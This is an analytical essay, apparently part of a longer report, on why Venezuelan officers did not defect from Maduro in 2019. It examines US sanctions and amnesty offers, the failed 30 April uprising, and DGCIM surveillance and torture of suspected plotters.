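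Few officers had sanctions to escape from. According to Wyss (2019), in *U.S. offers sanctions relief to Venezuelan military who betray Maduro*, the United States had by then sanctioned more than 65 current and former officials, including many of the high command. A Venezuelan academic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The military may hold the cards in Venezuela's leadership crisis* counted more than 3,000 generals and admirals. Even if all of those sanctioned had been serving generals or admirals, they would have made up only about 2 per cent of that total. For everyone else, Bolton's offer was in effect a promise not to impose sanctions later, which was worth little to an officer who kept his money in Venezuela or in cash.

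US statements about sanctions relief remained cautious. An undated White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Stands for Democracy in Venezuela*, repeats that the United States "will consider" relief and adds that officials must first take "concrete, measurable steps". Pence used the same verb in May, according to the White House transcript, although Argus Media's *US offers sanctions relief to Maduro officials* (2019) quotes him as promising that "we will grant" it. US officials had a sensible reason to keep their discretion, because an officer might otherwise have praised Guaidó, received relief and done nothing more. But this discretion also meant that the United States could refuse relief without breaking its word, and an officer would learn its decision only after he had broken with Maduro.

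On 15 February, nine days after Bolton's message, the Treasury added more of Maduro's inner circle to its sanctions list. They included Cristopher Figuera and General Iván Hernández Dala, who commanded both the presidential guard and military counter-intelligence, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2019). American officials later named Hernández Dala as one of the conspirators of 30 April. Sanctioning a man shortly before trying to recruit him lets the recruiter offer to lift the sanctions in return. Some officers may also have concluded that holding a powerful post under Maduro was enough to put them on the list, whatever they were privately considering.

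In a speech in Miami on 18 February, Trump told Venezuelan officers that they could accept Guaidó's amnesty and live in peace, or they would find "no safe harbor, no easy exit and no way out" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2019). Maduro answered on state television by asking who commanded the Venezuelan armed forces, "Donald Trump from Miami?", according to DW's *Trump to Venezuela's military* (2019). The reply was effective because an officer who might have left Maduro out of duty to the constitution now had to consider whether he would appear to be obeying a foreign president.

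### What officers could see before 30 April

Officers could also judge these promises by the experience of colleagues who had already deserted. The first large group crossed into Colombia around 23 February 2019, when the opposition tried to bring aid over the border. Scores of junior soldiers and police deserted there, but the military as a whole did not change sides, according to International Crisis Group's *A Glimmer of Light in Venezuela's Gloom* (2019).

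The Colombian government put the number of defectors at about 1,000 on 21 March. By 5 April 1,285 soldiers and police had defected, and by 24 April about 1,400 had crossed into Colombia and another 60 into Brazil. The main branches of the armed forces had about 125,000 members, so roughly 1 per cent had left. If the three counts are comparable, the rate of defections seems to have fallen from nearly 40 a day in the first month to 19 a day by early April and then to about 6. Disappointment could explain the decline, but so could tighter control of the border.

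Most of these men had left Maduro's forces without bringing Guaidó a barracks or a usable weapon, although some offered to go back and fight. Their defection also exposed a gap in his terms, because the amnesty bill offered no wages or housing to soldiers who had to flee, and no help getting their families out. The later accord on ranks dealt with their careers after a new government had taken office. But a sergeant in the border city of Cúcuta needed somewhere to live in March, and nobody could tell him when the new government would take office.

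For senior officers, the case of Hugo Carvajal was more discouraging. He had run Venezuelan military intelligence for years under Chávez, and on 21 February he released a video endorsing Guaidó and calling on soldiers to let the aid in. On 12 April, eighteen days before the uprising, Spanish police arrested him on an American warrant for drug trafficking, and the United States asked Spain to extradite him. The charges dated from 2011, and endorsing Guaidó had not stopped American prosecutors from pursuing them. The United States had not broken any published promise, because Bolton had offered relief from sanctions and had never mentioned criminal charges. But a serving general with a trafficking file would have taken little comfort from that.

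### The delisting of Cristopher Figuera

The United States best demonstrated its good faith a week after the uprising failed. On 7 May Pence announced that it was lifting all sanctions on Cristopher Figuera, 81 days after imposing them. The Treasury said that the step "demonstrates that U.S. sanctions need not be permanent" (quoted in Orrick's *OFAC lifts sanctions on former high-ranking Venezuelan official*, 2019). Pence said he hoped others would follow the general's example.

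The lifting of sanctions on a general who had broken with Maduro was the first time the Trump administration had kept its pledge to do this for defectors, according to Reuters' *U.S. Lifts Sanctions on Venezuelan General Who Broke with Maduro*. If so, General Carlos Rotondaro, under American sanctions since 2018, had not benefited from the pledge, although he had fled to Colombia and recognised Guaidó on 18 March, seven weeks before the announcement.

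The Treasury delisted Cristopher Figuera even though it had cited reports that he oversaw "mass torture" when it sanctioned him in February, according to Argus Media. Officers facing similar accusations could infer that the United States would forgive a great deal if they publicly broke with Maduro. They could also see that the United States had been able to act so fast because the Treasury could lift its own sanctions without a Venezuelan court or a new government.

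Cristopher Figuera had lost his post, his rank and his country. He spent nearly two months in hiding before he surfaced in the United States, where an American official described him as "a free man", according to Gulf Times. Lifting the sanctions restored only what the Treasury had taken from him in February, and it did not protect him from prosecution for torture. His case showed other officers that the Americans would keep their word, but also how little they gave him compared with what he had given up.

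### Indictments, then a transition plan

On 26 March 2020 the US Department of Justice announced charges, including narcoterrorism, drug trafficking and money laundering, against Maduro and more than a dozen of his officials. Five days later the State Department proposed a plan under which such officials might give up power peacefully. The host gave this account when introducing *A Conversation with U.S. Special Representative for Venezuela Elliott Abrams*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, and presented both steps as new tools for putting pressure on Maduro.

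The US plan was a considerable change of policy. Maduro and Guaidó would both step aside for a "Council of State", which would organise elections, as Abrams explained in an article quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Calls on Both Maduro, Guaido to Step Aside in Venezuela*. The vote would take place within six to twelve months. The plan also included an amnesty and a truth commission, and senior officers, governors and mayors would keep their posts during the transition, according to *U.S. calls for broad Venezuela transitional government* (Spetalnick, 2020).

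For officers, this improved on the terms of 2019 in two ways. First, commanders who kept their posts would also keep their troops, and could resist if the new authorities went back on the amnesty. Second, the exchange would happen in stages, so each side could see whether the other had kept its word before giving up anything more. Under the opening point of the U.S. State Department's *Democratic Transition Framework for Venezuela* (2020), the pro-government Constituent Assembly dissolves itself, and the United States then lifts the sanctions it had placed on people for belonging to it.

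The larger rewards would still come late. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that the United States would lift its sanctions only once a transitional government was in place and foreign security forces had left, according to Diálogo Américas. Members of the high command could keep their posts during the transition, but an elected government would follow within a year and could dismiss them.

The indictments did more damage, because the State Department could not drop the charges by itself. Padrino López was among the men charged, and the plan would have left him in office while American prosecutors were seeking his arrest. The charges also outlasted the people who drew up the plan. In 2026 he still faced drug-trafficking and other charges, which he denies, according to The Standard's *US lifts sanctions on Venezuela acting president opening door for assets control*. One defence of the timing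 is that an indictment makes staying with Maduro riskier and might push a frightened official towards a deal, but this works only if the deal removes the charge. Otherwise the official faces prosecution whether he accepts or refuses, and he is safer with an army and a friendly government around him.

### Too little, or impossible to believe

One explanation for the poor response is that the opposition and the United States made bad offers. The opposition could have set a deadline, defined which acts qualified, and said whether bribery was covered. The United States could have promised to lift sanctions within a set number of days, rather than saying it "will consider" lifting them. Either could have paid for housing and escape routes. None of this required an officer to trust the opposition's long-term intentions, and most of it was cheap compared with what the United States was already spending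 on the crisis.

The other explanation is that better drafting would have made no difference. Harold Trinkunas, a Stanford scholar of the Venezuelan military, told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership backed Maduro because "in a transition to democracy, they all will end up on trial". If commanders believed that, they would have expected any amnesty only to delay their trials. The opposition also grew weaker over time. *Recalibrating U.S. Policy in Venezuela* (Ramsey and Smilde, 2020) pointed out that by December 2020, 12 of the 15 members of Guaidó's cabinet were living in exile. That made his government's promises hard to rely on, however well they were worded.

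Both explanations are partly right, but for different officers. The second is more convincing for a general accused of trafficking or torture. He had most to fear from American courts and the International Criminal Court, and no Venezuelan opposition could bind either. A captain or a major with little on his record had less reason to fear a future democratic court. He needed somewhere to go if the attempt failed and money to live on in the meantime, and the published terms gave him neither. More precise terms might have persuaded some of these middle-ranking officers to change sides, but they could not have brought the high command with them.

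The lack of defections does not by itself show that officers distrusted the amnesty. An officer who believed it would still not have defected if he thought Guaidó was likely to lose, or if he expected the same terms later. The March 2020 plan offered commanders more security and still produced no transition. But by then Guaidó's prospects were much worse than a year earlier, and the indictments had come before the plan, so it is impossible to tell whether the better terms would have worked otherwise.

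International Crisis Group recommended a third approach in July 2019, while Norway was brokering talks between the two sides. It proposed guarantees against a winner-take-all result, including proportional representation in legislative elections, a restored upper chamber, and assurances that the winners would not persecute Maduro's supporters and would leave the military intact. Such guarantees are easier to believe than a pardon because the losers would keep seats in parliament and soldiers would keep their institution, which they could use to defend the guarantees. A later Atlantic Council analysis also argued that a transition would have to be gradual, with negotiated guarantees for all parties.

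But these were terms for a settlement with the whole government, and Maduro's representatives would have had to negotiate them. They gave an individual officer no reason to break with Maduro first. An officer who expected a settlement had good reason to stay on Maduro's side, since it would protect him along with everyone else without his having to risk his life.

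## Why the plan of 30 April 2019 stopped after its first step

No senior Venezuelan official wanted to be the first to break with Maduro, so the plotters of April 2019 arranged for several of them to do it in a fixed order. Each would act only after he had seen the man before him act. Cristopher Figuera, the intelligence chief, broke with Maduro before dawn on 30 April, but none of the other officials followed him.

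### Four moves in order

Opposition figures led by Guaidó had spent two months meeting senior members of Maduro's government, including officers accused of human rights abuses. They met in Panama, the Dominican Republic and Bogotá, according to *Venezuela's Opposition Came Close to Ousting the President* (Forero, de Córdoba and Vyas, 2019). Venezuelans with connections on both sides had offered to act as go-betweens. At least one of them was under American sanctions and hoped for leniency, three people told Bloomberg reporters (*Venezuela's failed uprising*, Buenos Aires Times, 2019). Elliott Abrams, the US envoy for Venezuela, said the talks had produced a 15-point document that included a "dignified exit" for Maduro and elections within a year.

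Axios' *The day Maduro almost fell*, based on interviews with several of the people involved, describes the plan as a row of dominoes. Cristopher Figuera would let Leopoldo López out of house arrest. Moreno's court would then declare Maduro illegitimate and restore the National Assembly's authority. Padrino López would publicly declare the armed forces' support for the ruling. The lower ranks and the public would rally to Guaidó quickly enough to leave Maduro no way out.

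The American version began differently. Bolton (2020), in *Traduccion del ESTI capitulo Venezuela libro de Bolton*, a Spanish translation of the Venezuela chapter of his memoir, says he expected the court to act first by declaring the pro-government Constituent Assembly illegal. Maduro would then resign and the armed forces would recognise Guaidó. This sequence does not include the release of López, and Bolton writes that the release made the commanders in the plot more uneasy. If he is right, some of the plotters had not expected López to be released so early, or at all.

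### What the ruling was for

Opposition officials later conceded that Moreno's support alone might not have forced Maduro out. They wanted a ruling for its effect on officers, according to a *Washington Post* report that the NZ Herald republished. Its reporters interviewed three unnamed people: a participant in the talks, a senior opposition official and a senior American official.

Guaidó had been asking officers to disobey their commander-in-chief based on his own claim to the presidency. A ruling against Maduro would have let them say they were obeying the country's highest court, which would also have been a useful defence at a court martial if the attempt failed. Because Maduro's allies filled that court, every officer would also have seen from the ruling that people close to the president were abandoning him.

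A public judgment followed by an order from the defence minister would also have become common knowledge within minutes, unlike the private talks. An order passed down the normal chain of command would have reduced the danger of units fighting each other.

The order of moves suited Padrino López better than Moreno. Padrino López, the minister, could wait until the ruling had been issued. Moreno, a judge with no troops, had to sign it before he knew whether Padrino López would keep his word. Suppose that each man needed to be 77 per cent sure of success, as in the payoff model's first example, and that Padrino López would have been 80 per cent sure once he had seen a ruling. If Moreno saw only a 70 per cent chance that Padrino López would follow him, he would not rule. The plan would then stop, even though Padrino López would have kept his promise.

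Moreno's reported behaviour fits this position. On 23 April, Cristopher Figuera and César Omaña, a Venezuelan businessman based in Miami, visited him at his house in Caracas to settle the agreement. An unnamed participant told the *Washington Post* that Moreno raised doubts about Guaidó and suggested that he might lead the country temporarily himself. Moreno had already asked for more than $100 million, partly to bribe fellow judges and partly as a personal safety net, according to Newsweek's summary of Cristopher Figuera's interview with the *Post*. Caracas Chronicles' *Fleeing to the Empire* (2019) puts the sum at "dozens of millions". Greed would explain the demand, but so would fear, since a judge who may have to flee needs money abroad. Moreno denies any part in the plot. The accounts of the evening may have fewer independent sources than they seem to, because only four men were on the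 terrace and the unnamed participant could be Cristopher Figuera.

### The early start

According to most accounts, the plotters had chosen 1 May, the day for which Guaidó had already called mass demonstrations. Bolton gives 30 April as the agreed date, after earlier delays, but he also writes that the plotters brought the timetable forward, which makes sense only if they had planned to act later.

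The explanations for the change differ. Opposition officials told the *Washington Post* that Cristopher Figuera had sent a text message saying that he was about to lose his post and that the government would soon move López back to a prison cell. They had also heard that the government was preparing to act against Guaidó. Cristopher Figuera later said he had learned that colectivos, the armed civilian groups that support the government, were planning a large attack on the May Day marches. Bolton writes that the plotters suspected on Monday night that the Cubans had found them out. These explanations could all be true. A leak would have endangered everyone in the plot, and Bolton writes that Moreno grew more nervous as word of the plot spread. But in these accounts Cristopher Figuera was the only senior official about to lose his post.

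This may be why only Cristopher Figuera moved. An officer in the payoff model usually does best to wait, but he can't wait if he expects to lose his command the next day, and perhaps his freedom soon after. Cristopher Figuera also had less to lose because his wife had flown to the United States two days before the uprising. Padrino López still had his ministry and could wait to see what happened. When Cristopher Figuera told him about the new date, Padrino López called the idea "crazy", according to Newsweek.

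### From dawn to evening

*How plot to oust Venezuela's Maduro fell apart at the last minute* (Pleasance, 2019) reports that the messages that set off the early start came at about one in the morning. At 5.25 a.m. Caracas time, Pompeo telephoned Bolton in Washington. Pompeo said that López was free and that Padrino López had gone to meet Guaidó and would soon tell Maduro to leave. Bolton later learned that Padrino López and Guaidó had not met.

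Guaidó's video appeared at about 5.40, according to Miami Herald's *It seemed like Maduro's ouster from Venezuela was imminent. What went wrong?*. He claimed that key military units supported him and called on the rest to join. This was close to the bluff that Singh recommends to plotters, but people nearby could check it. Guaidó said he was at La Carlota, and American officials at first heard that the base had changed sides. But he was outside it, in the Altamira district, and the troops inside soon fired tear gas and pellets at the crowd, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The (few) Known Facts of April 30th*. International Crisis Group later established that the soldiers with him came from the National Guard detachment that protected the parliament, so their presence was weak evidence that the army supported him.

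The uprising was failing in Caracas before many of the people it depended on had heard of it. Ninety minutes after it began, Moreno telephoned state television and condemned it. Within an hour or two, the SEBIN agents near the base had disappeared, followed by the Guard's armoured vehicles. By 8 a.m. the remaining soldiers were nervously asking for help in finding asylum, a participant told International Crisis Group. In Maracaibo, where the power was out, news of López's release was only just spreading. With Twitter and YouTube partly blocked, protesters there and elsewhere organised through WhatsApp.

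Guaidó's allies abroad waited longer. Francisco Santos, the Colombian ambassador in Washington, had heard beforehand that "everything had been tied up". He told Axios that he began to doubt it when nothing had happened after four or five hours. Carlos Vecchio, Guaidó's ambassador there, said he kept expecting the moves that the opposition had negotiated. In Caracas, the organisers were still calling Moreno, who did not answer, and officers who had promised to come to La Carlota stayed away.

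During the morning a rumour spread that General Jesús Suárez Chourio, a powerful army commander, was behind the uprising, but he declared his loyalty to Maduro. Bolton recalls a similar rumour about him in February, before the failed attempt to bring in aid, so officers who remembered it had reason to discount the new one. By noon Maduro and several senior officers had announced on Twitter that they were united. Guaidó and López, unable to enter the base, fell back to Altamira square and then led a march towards the city centre. Colectivos fired on the march in the Chacao district.

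In the early afternoon Bolton told reporters outside the White House that Padrino López, Moreno and General Hernández Dala, the head of the presidential guard, had all agreed that Maduro had to go, and that they needed to act that afternoon or evening. He later told Axios he wanted everybody to know that people in the government had been part of the plot. His remarks at the White House made the three men's alleged promises public, but officers who heard them also learned that none of the three had acted since dawn. The three men now found it harder to wait unnoticed. They had to act at once or show that Bolton was wrong, while Maduro appeared to be winning.

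Padrino López said early in the day that everything was normal. In a televised statement he denounced an "aggression directed by the North American empire" and threatened to use the full force of the military against anyone who marched on the presidency. By 4 p.m., 25 of the rebel soldiers were seeking asylum at the Brazilian embassy, while Leopoldo López and his family went first to the Chilean embassy and then to the Spanish ambassador's residence. At about 9 p.m. Maduro addressed the country and reappointed Gustavo González López as director of SEBIN.

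Four protesters died and more than 200 people were injured, according to Axios. Reports written that evening gave lower figures of one death and about 60 wounded. No reliable total for arrests has emerged. Caracas Chronicles reported that dozens were detained that day, and a few days later the authorities had issued 18 arrest warrants, including one for López, according to dwkcommentaries' *Comments on Cuba by the U.S. Commander of U.S. Southern Command*. The government also arrested the deputy chair of the National Assembly, and its announcement that it would lift deputies' immunity drove many of them into hiding or exile. Moreno's court charged opposition figures with treason and other crimes.

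Most of the army seems to have taken no part in the events of 30 April. International Crisis Group concluded that "not a single military unit" had backed Guaidó in the end. Estimates of how many individuals did so range from the few dozen seen near the base to the low hundreds. Brian Fonseca, a former analyst for the US military's Southern Command, gave the higher figure to the Miami Herald that day, but he saw no comparable split in the army, which he considered the most important branch. Caracas Chronicles noted that no tank, helicopter or warplane had moved against armed rebels in the middle of the capital. The National Guard, the police and the colectivos did most of the fighting for Maduro.

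### "We never received a no from anybody"

A person who had coordinated between the opposition and the government told Axios, "We spoke to everybody and we never received a no from anybody". By "everybody" the source meant Moreno, Padrino López and others close to Maduro. The lack of refusals is evidence that nobody had any reason to say no to what the organisers asked. It is weaker evidence that the plot had spread widely, which is what the source meant to show.

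An official who meant to act would say yes to the organisers. So would one who meant to wait, because agreeing gave him a claim to protection if Guaidó won, and refusing might have lost him that claim. A loyal official had the strongest reason to agree, since the organisers would then tell him more, which he could pass on to Maduro. Suppose that among ten officials two would act, five would wait and three were informers. If all ten say yes, the organisers have learned nothing from asking, and the chance that any given official will act is still one in five.

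Agreeing did carry some danger, because Maduro could have found out. But an official confronted by Maduro could say he had been gathering information, which would be hard to disprove without a signature or a recording. The promises may also have been weaker than the organisers later implied. Axios leaves open whether all the officials were ready to do what the plan required, or whether some would have abandoned Maduro only once he was clearly about to go. Maduro never reached that point, so any official who had promised only that much did not break his promise by staying with him.

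The organisers could have learned more by asking for something that an insincere man would refuse to give. A judge could have handed over a signed draft of the ruling. A general could have moved a trusted battalion to an agreed place or sent his family abroad. Cristopher Figuera's wife did leave, and he then did what he had promised. Bolton writes that the wives of many other senior officials had also left Venezuela. If that is true, sending family abroad was an imperfect test, because it is just as useful to a man who is waiting to see who wins.

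There were also warnings in the last week. Cristopher Figuera said that when he met Moreno and Padrino López on 27 April, the two men kept glancing at each other nervously. He said he telephoned Padrino López the next day and found him watching *Avengers: Endgame* and unwilling to talk. Cristopher Figuera was explaining why others had let him down, and these details would probably have seemed less significant if the plan had worked.

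American officials also saw more agreement than there was. In the spring Bolton had posted a series of messages urging Padrino López to do the right thing under the constitution. The minister told a journalist that he was already doing so, and that this meant respecting the will of the people. Bolton took this as a sign that the messages were influencing him, though any loyal minister could have said the same.

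### How Maduro treated the suspects

Maduro did not dismiss the commanders whom the Americans had named. The Axios source said that "Maduro kept his cool" and assured the commanders of his loyalty to them. The source added that the armed forces might have turned on him if he had fired them. Caracas Chronicles' *Kneeling and Chained* (2019) reports that on 2 May he appeared at the military academy with the high command, including Padrino López and Hernández Dala, in a broadcast that every television and radio station had to carry. Padrino López said they had come to "ratify our loyalty" to Maduro, whom he called the only president.

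Reassuring the commanders was safer than punishing them, because a general who expects dismissal or arrest has nothing left to gain by waiting. Cristopher Figuera was in that position on the night of 29 April, but he was an intelligence chief, and Padrino López had far more troops. The broadcast also showed junior officers that the men said to have changed sides were still standing next to the president. Appearing in it would also have made it harder for the commanders to convince the opposition that they had been on its side.

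Maduro also gave the other three a way to deny everything. He called Cristopher Figuera a CIA "mole", according to Q Costa Rica, and accused him of inventing the story that implicated them, according to OnCuba News. This put the blame for the whole plot on Cristopher Figuera, who was already out of reach.

Maduro's restraint has other possible explanations. Analysts cited in the report that the NZ Herald republished suggested that the officials had only pretended to be interested so they could learn about the plot, in which case he had no reason to punish them, or that he was too weak to act against them. Bolton also attributes the absence of mass arrests to Maduro's fear that a harsh response would turn the military against him. But International Crisis Group describes a widespread crackdown after 30 April, so Maduro was evidently willing to arrest politicians, even though he left the senior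 commanders alone.

### Why nobody made the second move

Bolton partly blames Trump, who he says was ready to support Guaidó one moment and abandon him the next. His memoir has some evidence of this. Trump said in early March that Guaidó did not have what it takes, and the Treasury resisted a plan to encourage officials by taking some of their relatives off the sanctions list. But these were mostly private disputes in Washington, and Bolton does not show that Moreno or Padrino López knew about them. Bolton also had an interest in blaming Trump, and Brookings' *Bolton’s book reveals a botched bureaucratic process on Venezuela* observes that he blames almost everyone except himself.

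The Brookings article puts more weight on faulty intelligence, arguing that American officials relied too heavily on exiles and had few ways to check what they heard, especially after Pompeo withdrew the embassy staff in March. Bolton's own account supports this criticism. He writes that by April he and his colleagues had no doubt that most of the military firmly backed Guaidó. Only about 1,400 soldiers and police had deserted. On the morning of the uprising he received false reports about Padrino López, about La Carlota and about rebel units seizing radio and television stations. Better intelligence might have led the Americans to advise against the attempt, but their bad intelligence does not explain why a judge in Caracas kept silent.

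Pompeo said that Maduro's plane was on the tarmac, ready to take him to Cuba, until "the Russians indicated he should stay", as quoted in Defense One's *How an Elaborate Plan to Topple Venezuela’s President Went Wrong* (2019). Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that Maduro had planned to flee, but Russia, Cuba and Maduro deny the story, and the American government has never published evidence for it. Even if true, it explains why Maduro stayed, but not why his officials failed to act, since Moreno had condemned the uprising within ninety minutes. The claim that the Cubans discovered the plot matters more, because discovery would have given the conspirators good reason to stop. Bolton makes this claim confidently, though in his own text he describes it as a suspicion among the plotters. Santos also thought the opposition had underestimated Maduro's ability to penetrate its communications.

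The early start is a better-supported explanation. Crisis Group said the next day that it had harmed the opposition's chances. Caracas Chronicles reported that, before Bolton spoke, sources had told three journalists from different outlets that senior officers in a coordinated operation had stepped back because Guaidó moved a day early. The journalists' reports are useful because they were published before American officials had settled on an explanation, although the sources may all have belonged to the opposition. Some government insiders also told Bloomberg that seeing López put them off, because they thought he was an unreliable hothead and nobody had warned them he would appear. One Venezuelan involved in the plot said that López had insisted on appearing and Guaidó had given in.

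But a day's delay would have mattered less if the officials had been committed. Moreno was already hesitating on 23 April, and according to Bolton the date had been pushed back before. Only one of the four planned moves took place, and the man who made it was about to lose his job. Guaidó and Bolton both say the attempt came very close to success, but they have an obvious interest in saying so.

Accounts differ on whether the officials ever intended to change sides. Cristopher Figuera told the *Washington Post* that Moreno and Padrino López lost their nerve, according to Gulf Times, which notes that the Post could not verify his claims. If he was right, he had at least judged their intentions correctly when he risked his career on them. Bolton writes at one point that several leaders had committed themselves and then lost courage, but elsewhere that the generals either never intended to defect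 or were waiting to see how the day went. The Axios source also described hedging, saying that the insiders had never fully trusted the opposition's promises and that the military would only ever side with the winner.

Others suspect a double cross. Two unnamed administration officials said that Trump believed Bolton and his adviser on Latin America "got played" by the opposition and by Maduro's officials, according to a press report excerpted by Small Wars Journal. One person close to the talks told Bloomberg that Padrino López had kept Maduro, the Russians and the Cubans informed throughout, while Moreno and Hernández Dala had been ready to go ahead. A former American diplomat told the Miami Herald that he had known of Guaidó's plan for at least ten days, and that Maduro's government had probably known too and approved of its officials' contacts with the opposition. Bolton, however, writes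 that the uprising took Maduro by surprise and that his guards rushed him to Fort Tiuna, a military base. If Maduro had known the whole plan, he could also have replaced his intelligence chief before the chief freed Leopoldo López.

Hedging explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It explains why officials promised support so easily, became nervous once the date changed, stayed silent during the morning and declared their loyalty afterwards, without assuming that Maduro knew everything or that his officials were brave until the last night. It also fits with Padrino López having told Maduro about some of the talks, because a minister unsure who would win could protect himself by promising the opposition his support and telling the president that the opposition had asked for it.

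## Surveillance, punishment and profit in the Venezuelan armed forces

Padrino López could make promises to both sides in April 2019 because Maduro needed him and could not easily replace him. A colonel took a much greater risk by doing the same, since counter-intelligence agents lived in his barracks and might be listening to his telephone. Over the previous decade, Chávez and then Maduro had made joining a plot far more dangerous. They had also given senior officers businesses that they could lose if the government fell.

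### How Cuba helped to rebuild military intelligence

Chávez had reason to distrust his intelligence officers. Men from the Directorate of Military Intelligence arrested him after his failed coup in 1992, and some of its senior officials joined the coup that removed him for two days in April 2002. In *Special Report*, a Reuters investigation, Berwick (2019) traces the larger change to December 2007, when Chávez lost a referendum that would have let him stand for re-election indefinitely. Three former advisers said he turned to Fidel Castro, who told him to ensure he had absolute control of the military.

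On 26 May 2008 the Venezuelan defence minister and a Cuban deputy minister signed two agreements, which Berwick reviewed. The first put Cuba's defence ministry in charge of restructuring the directorate. Venezuela would send groups of up to 40 officers to Havana for up to three months to learn to handle secret informants and run criminal investigations, and the Cubans would vet their CVs beforehand. Under the second, a group of eight Cuban military experts would send advisers to inspect Venezuelan units and train soldiers. The directorate, which had mostly watched foreign rivals, was now to watch Venezuelan soldiers, including senior commanders.

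In 2011 Chávez added "counterintelligence" to the name of the military intelligence agency, which became the DGCIM. It grew from a few hundred agents early in his presidency to at least 1,500 by 2019. More than 20 former military and intelligence officials told Berwick how it worked. Some agents posed as ordinary soldiers and lived with the troops, while others wore black uniforms and encouraged soldiers to report on each other. A team of about 40 at headquarters intercepted communications with software from an Italian company, and after 2014 the agency tapped more senior officers' telephones.

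How much the Cubans ran from day to day is less certain. Opposition and American officials spoke of 25,000 Cuban security personnel in Venezuela, while Cuba denied taking part in military or security operations there. Crisis Group's *Venezuela's Military Enigma* (2019) accepts that Cuban expertise helped the government detect rebellion but warns that people often distort the extent of Cuba's role for political purposes. Cristopher Figuera, who by then had every reason to embarrass Maduro, called Cuban influence inside military intelligence "a myth". UN investigators later reviewed confidential agreements, the earliest from 2006, that gave Cuba a formal role in restructuring the service and training its officers, according to a passage from their 2022 report in CubaBrief's *Cuba's links to Iran, Venezuela and Russia*. When American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, 32 Cuban military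 and intelligence personnel died defending him, according to Probe International's *Deaths of Cuban Intelligence Agents Highlights Cuba's Role in Sustaining Authoritarianism* (2026). The deaths are good evidence that Cubans guarded the president, but little evidence of who decided which Venezuelan officers to arrest. The documents better support the claim that Cuba helped design and teach the system than the claim that it operated it.

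### Why plots were hard to keep secret

An officer who wants others to join a plot has to ask them, and each person he asks may report him. Suppose that one officer in twenty is an informer. The chance that a plot has no informers is then 77 per cent with five recruits, 36 per cent with twenty and 8 per cent with fifty. A plot small enough to stay secret is usually too small to bring down a government, particularly one protected by several armed services.

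The DGCIM also treated ordinary contact between officers as suspicious. In March 2018 agents took Lieutenant Colonel Igbert Marín, who commanded an army brigade in Caracas, to a meeting with Padrino López and Hernández Dala. They told him they had video of him conspiring with eight other officers. According to his wife, who was also one of his lawyers, Marín said it was a gathering of old academy classmates, and nobody showed him the video. Whether or not he was plotting, other commanders could conclude that dinner with classmates was now dangerous. Such dinners were also one of their few chances to find out what colleagues thought of Maduro.

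Two months later DGCIM analysts reported that special forces commanders were planning a coup to stop the presidential election of 20 May 2018. The service arrested 30 officers and two civilians that month. The UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2020) reconstructs several of the arrests. Major Isaías Falcón led a special forces squadron at Maracay, west of Caracas. On 17 May the armed forces' operational commander ordered him to the capital, supposedly to help with election security. Falcón left his men to follow what looked like a routine order, and two days later eight DGCIM agents disarmed him at La Carlota. Prosecutors also used a statement in which a lieutenant detained in the same operation incriminated the others. The lieutenant soon went free and deserted a month later.

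The government publicised its infiltration. Ministers went on television within hours or days of an arrest, sometimes with footage that informants had filmed at the plotters' meetings. In late January 2019 agents caught Oswaldo García Palomo, a retired National Guard colonel who had admitted taking part in an earlier attempt to overthrow Maduro. According to the title of an online recording of the communications minister's press conference about him, agents had made him believe that soldiers in Caracas were about to rise. If that was how they caught him, any officer who later heard of a planned uprising had to wonder whether the DGCIM had invented it, because a real organiser would have sounded the same.

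### Detention and torture

The UN mission received a list of 339 arrests of soldiers and associated civilians between 2014 and 2020 from Foro Penal, a Venezuelan legal aid group. Of those arrested, 187 were still in detention in mid-2020. Counts for 2019 vary. The National Assembly put the number of detained military personnel at 200 or more, and Citizen Control, a group that studies the armed forces, put it above 300, while Crisis Group cited local organisations that counted at least 100 soldiers as political prisoners. Even 339 arrests over six years is fewer than three for every thousand members of the armed forces. Since most soldiers never plotted anything, the risk to an officer thinking of joining a plot depended on the share of plotters that agents caught. Nobody knows that share, because nobody can count the plots that were abandoned unnoticed.

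Foro Penal also recorded 250 cases of torture of military dissidents and their associates. The mission examined 77 and found reasonable grounds to believe that DGCIM agents had beaten detainees with bats, suffocated them, given them electric shocks and raped or threatened to rape them. It found that the violence had increased markedly since 2017. The investigators worked from 274 interviews, court files and verified video, and required a second credible source for each incident. The government did not let them into the country or answer their letters, so its side of most cases is missing. Their standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission concluded that the authorities and armed groups supporting them had committed crimes against humanity, as Human Rights Watch reported at the time.

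Captain Luis de la Sotta, one of the special forces officers from May 2018, spent 33 days without outside contact in a padded cell that guards called the Crazy Room. When his family first saw him, he had broken ribs and did not know what time it was. He told a judge he had been tortured, and she sent him back to the same building. More than two years after his arrest, he was still awaiting trial.

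Relatives were at risk too. In February 2018, agents looking for García Palomo handcuffed and hooded his wife and son and took them to secret houses for questioning. The mission found that agents sexually assaulted or tortured female relatives in such houses. In the payoff model, this danger increases C, what an officer loses by joining a challenger who fails, and the published amnesty did nothing to reduce it.

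The best-known victim was Captain Rafael Acosta Arévalo of the navy. He disappeared on 21 June 2019, although the official record dates his arrest to the 26th. He appeared in court on the 28th and died in DGCIM custody the next day. The UN mission attributed his death to torture. The chief prosecutor said that Acosta Arévalo had taken part in a right-wing plot, which his wife denied. On 1 July the prosecutor announced homicide charges against two agents without giving a cause of death. Acosta Arévalo died two months after Guaidó's uprising, so his death cannot explain why officers held back on 30 April. But they already had the 2018 cases to consider, and García Palomo's lawyers had told a court in February that their client showed clear marks of torture.

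Agents also punished people who had done very little. Daniel, a lieutenant who spoke to Berwick under his first name, had gone to some opposition marches and enrolled at a university that the DGCIM considered hostile. He said that agents beat him until two of his vertebrae broke. Punishing such people could backfire, because loyalty protects an officer less if he may be arrested anyway. In the payoff model, a one-in-ten chance that a loyal officer receives the full punishment if Maduro survives lowers his threshold for joining only from 0.77 to 0.75, but a nine-in-ten chance lowers it to 0.25. This suggests that Maduro could frighten many officers at little risk to himself, provided that few became certain they were next, as Cristopher Figuera nearly was on the night of 29 April.

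The UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the independent international fact-finding Mission* (2022) reports that the peak of illegal arrests and torture ended in 2019, largely because the government had by then crushed most dissent. A fall in arrests after that year is therefore poor evidence that officers had become more content or less afraid.

### What the generals owned

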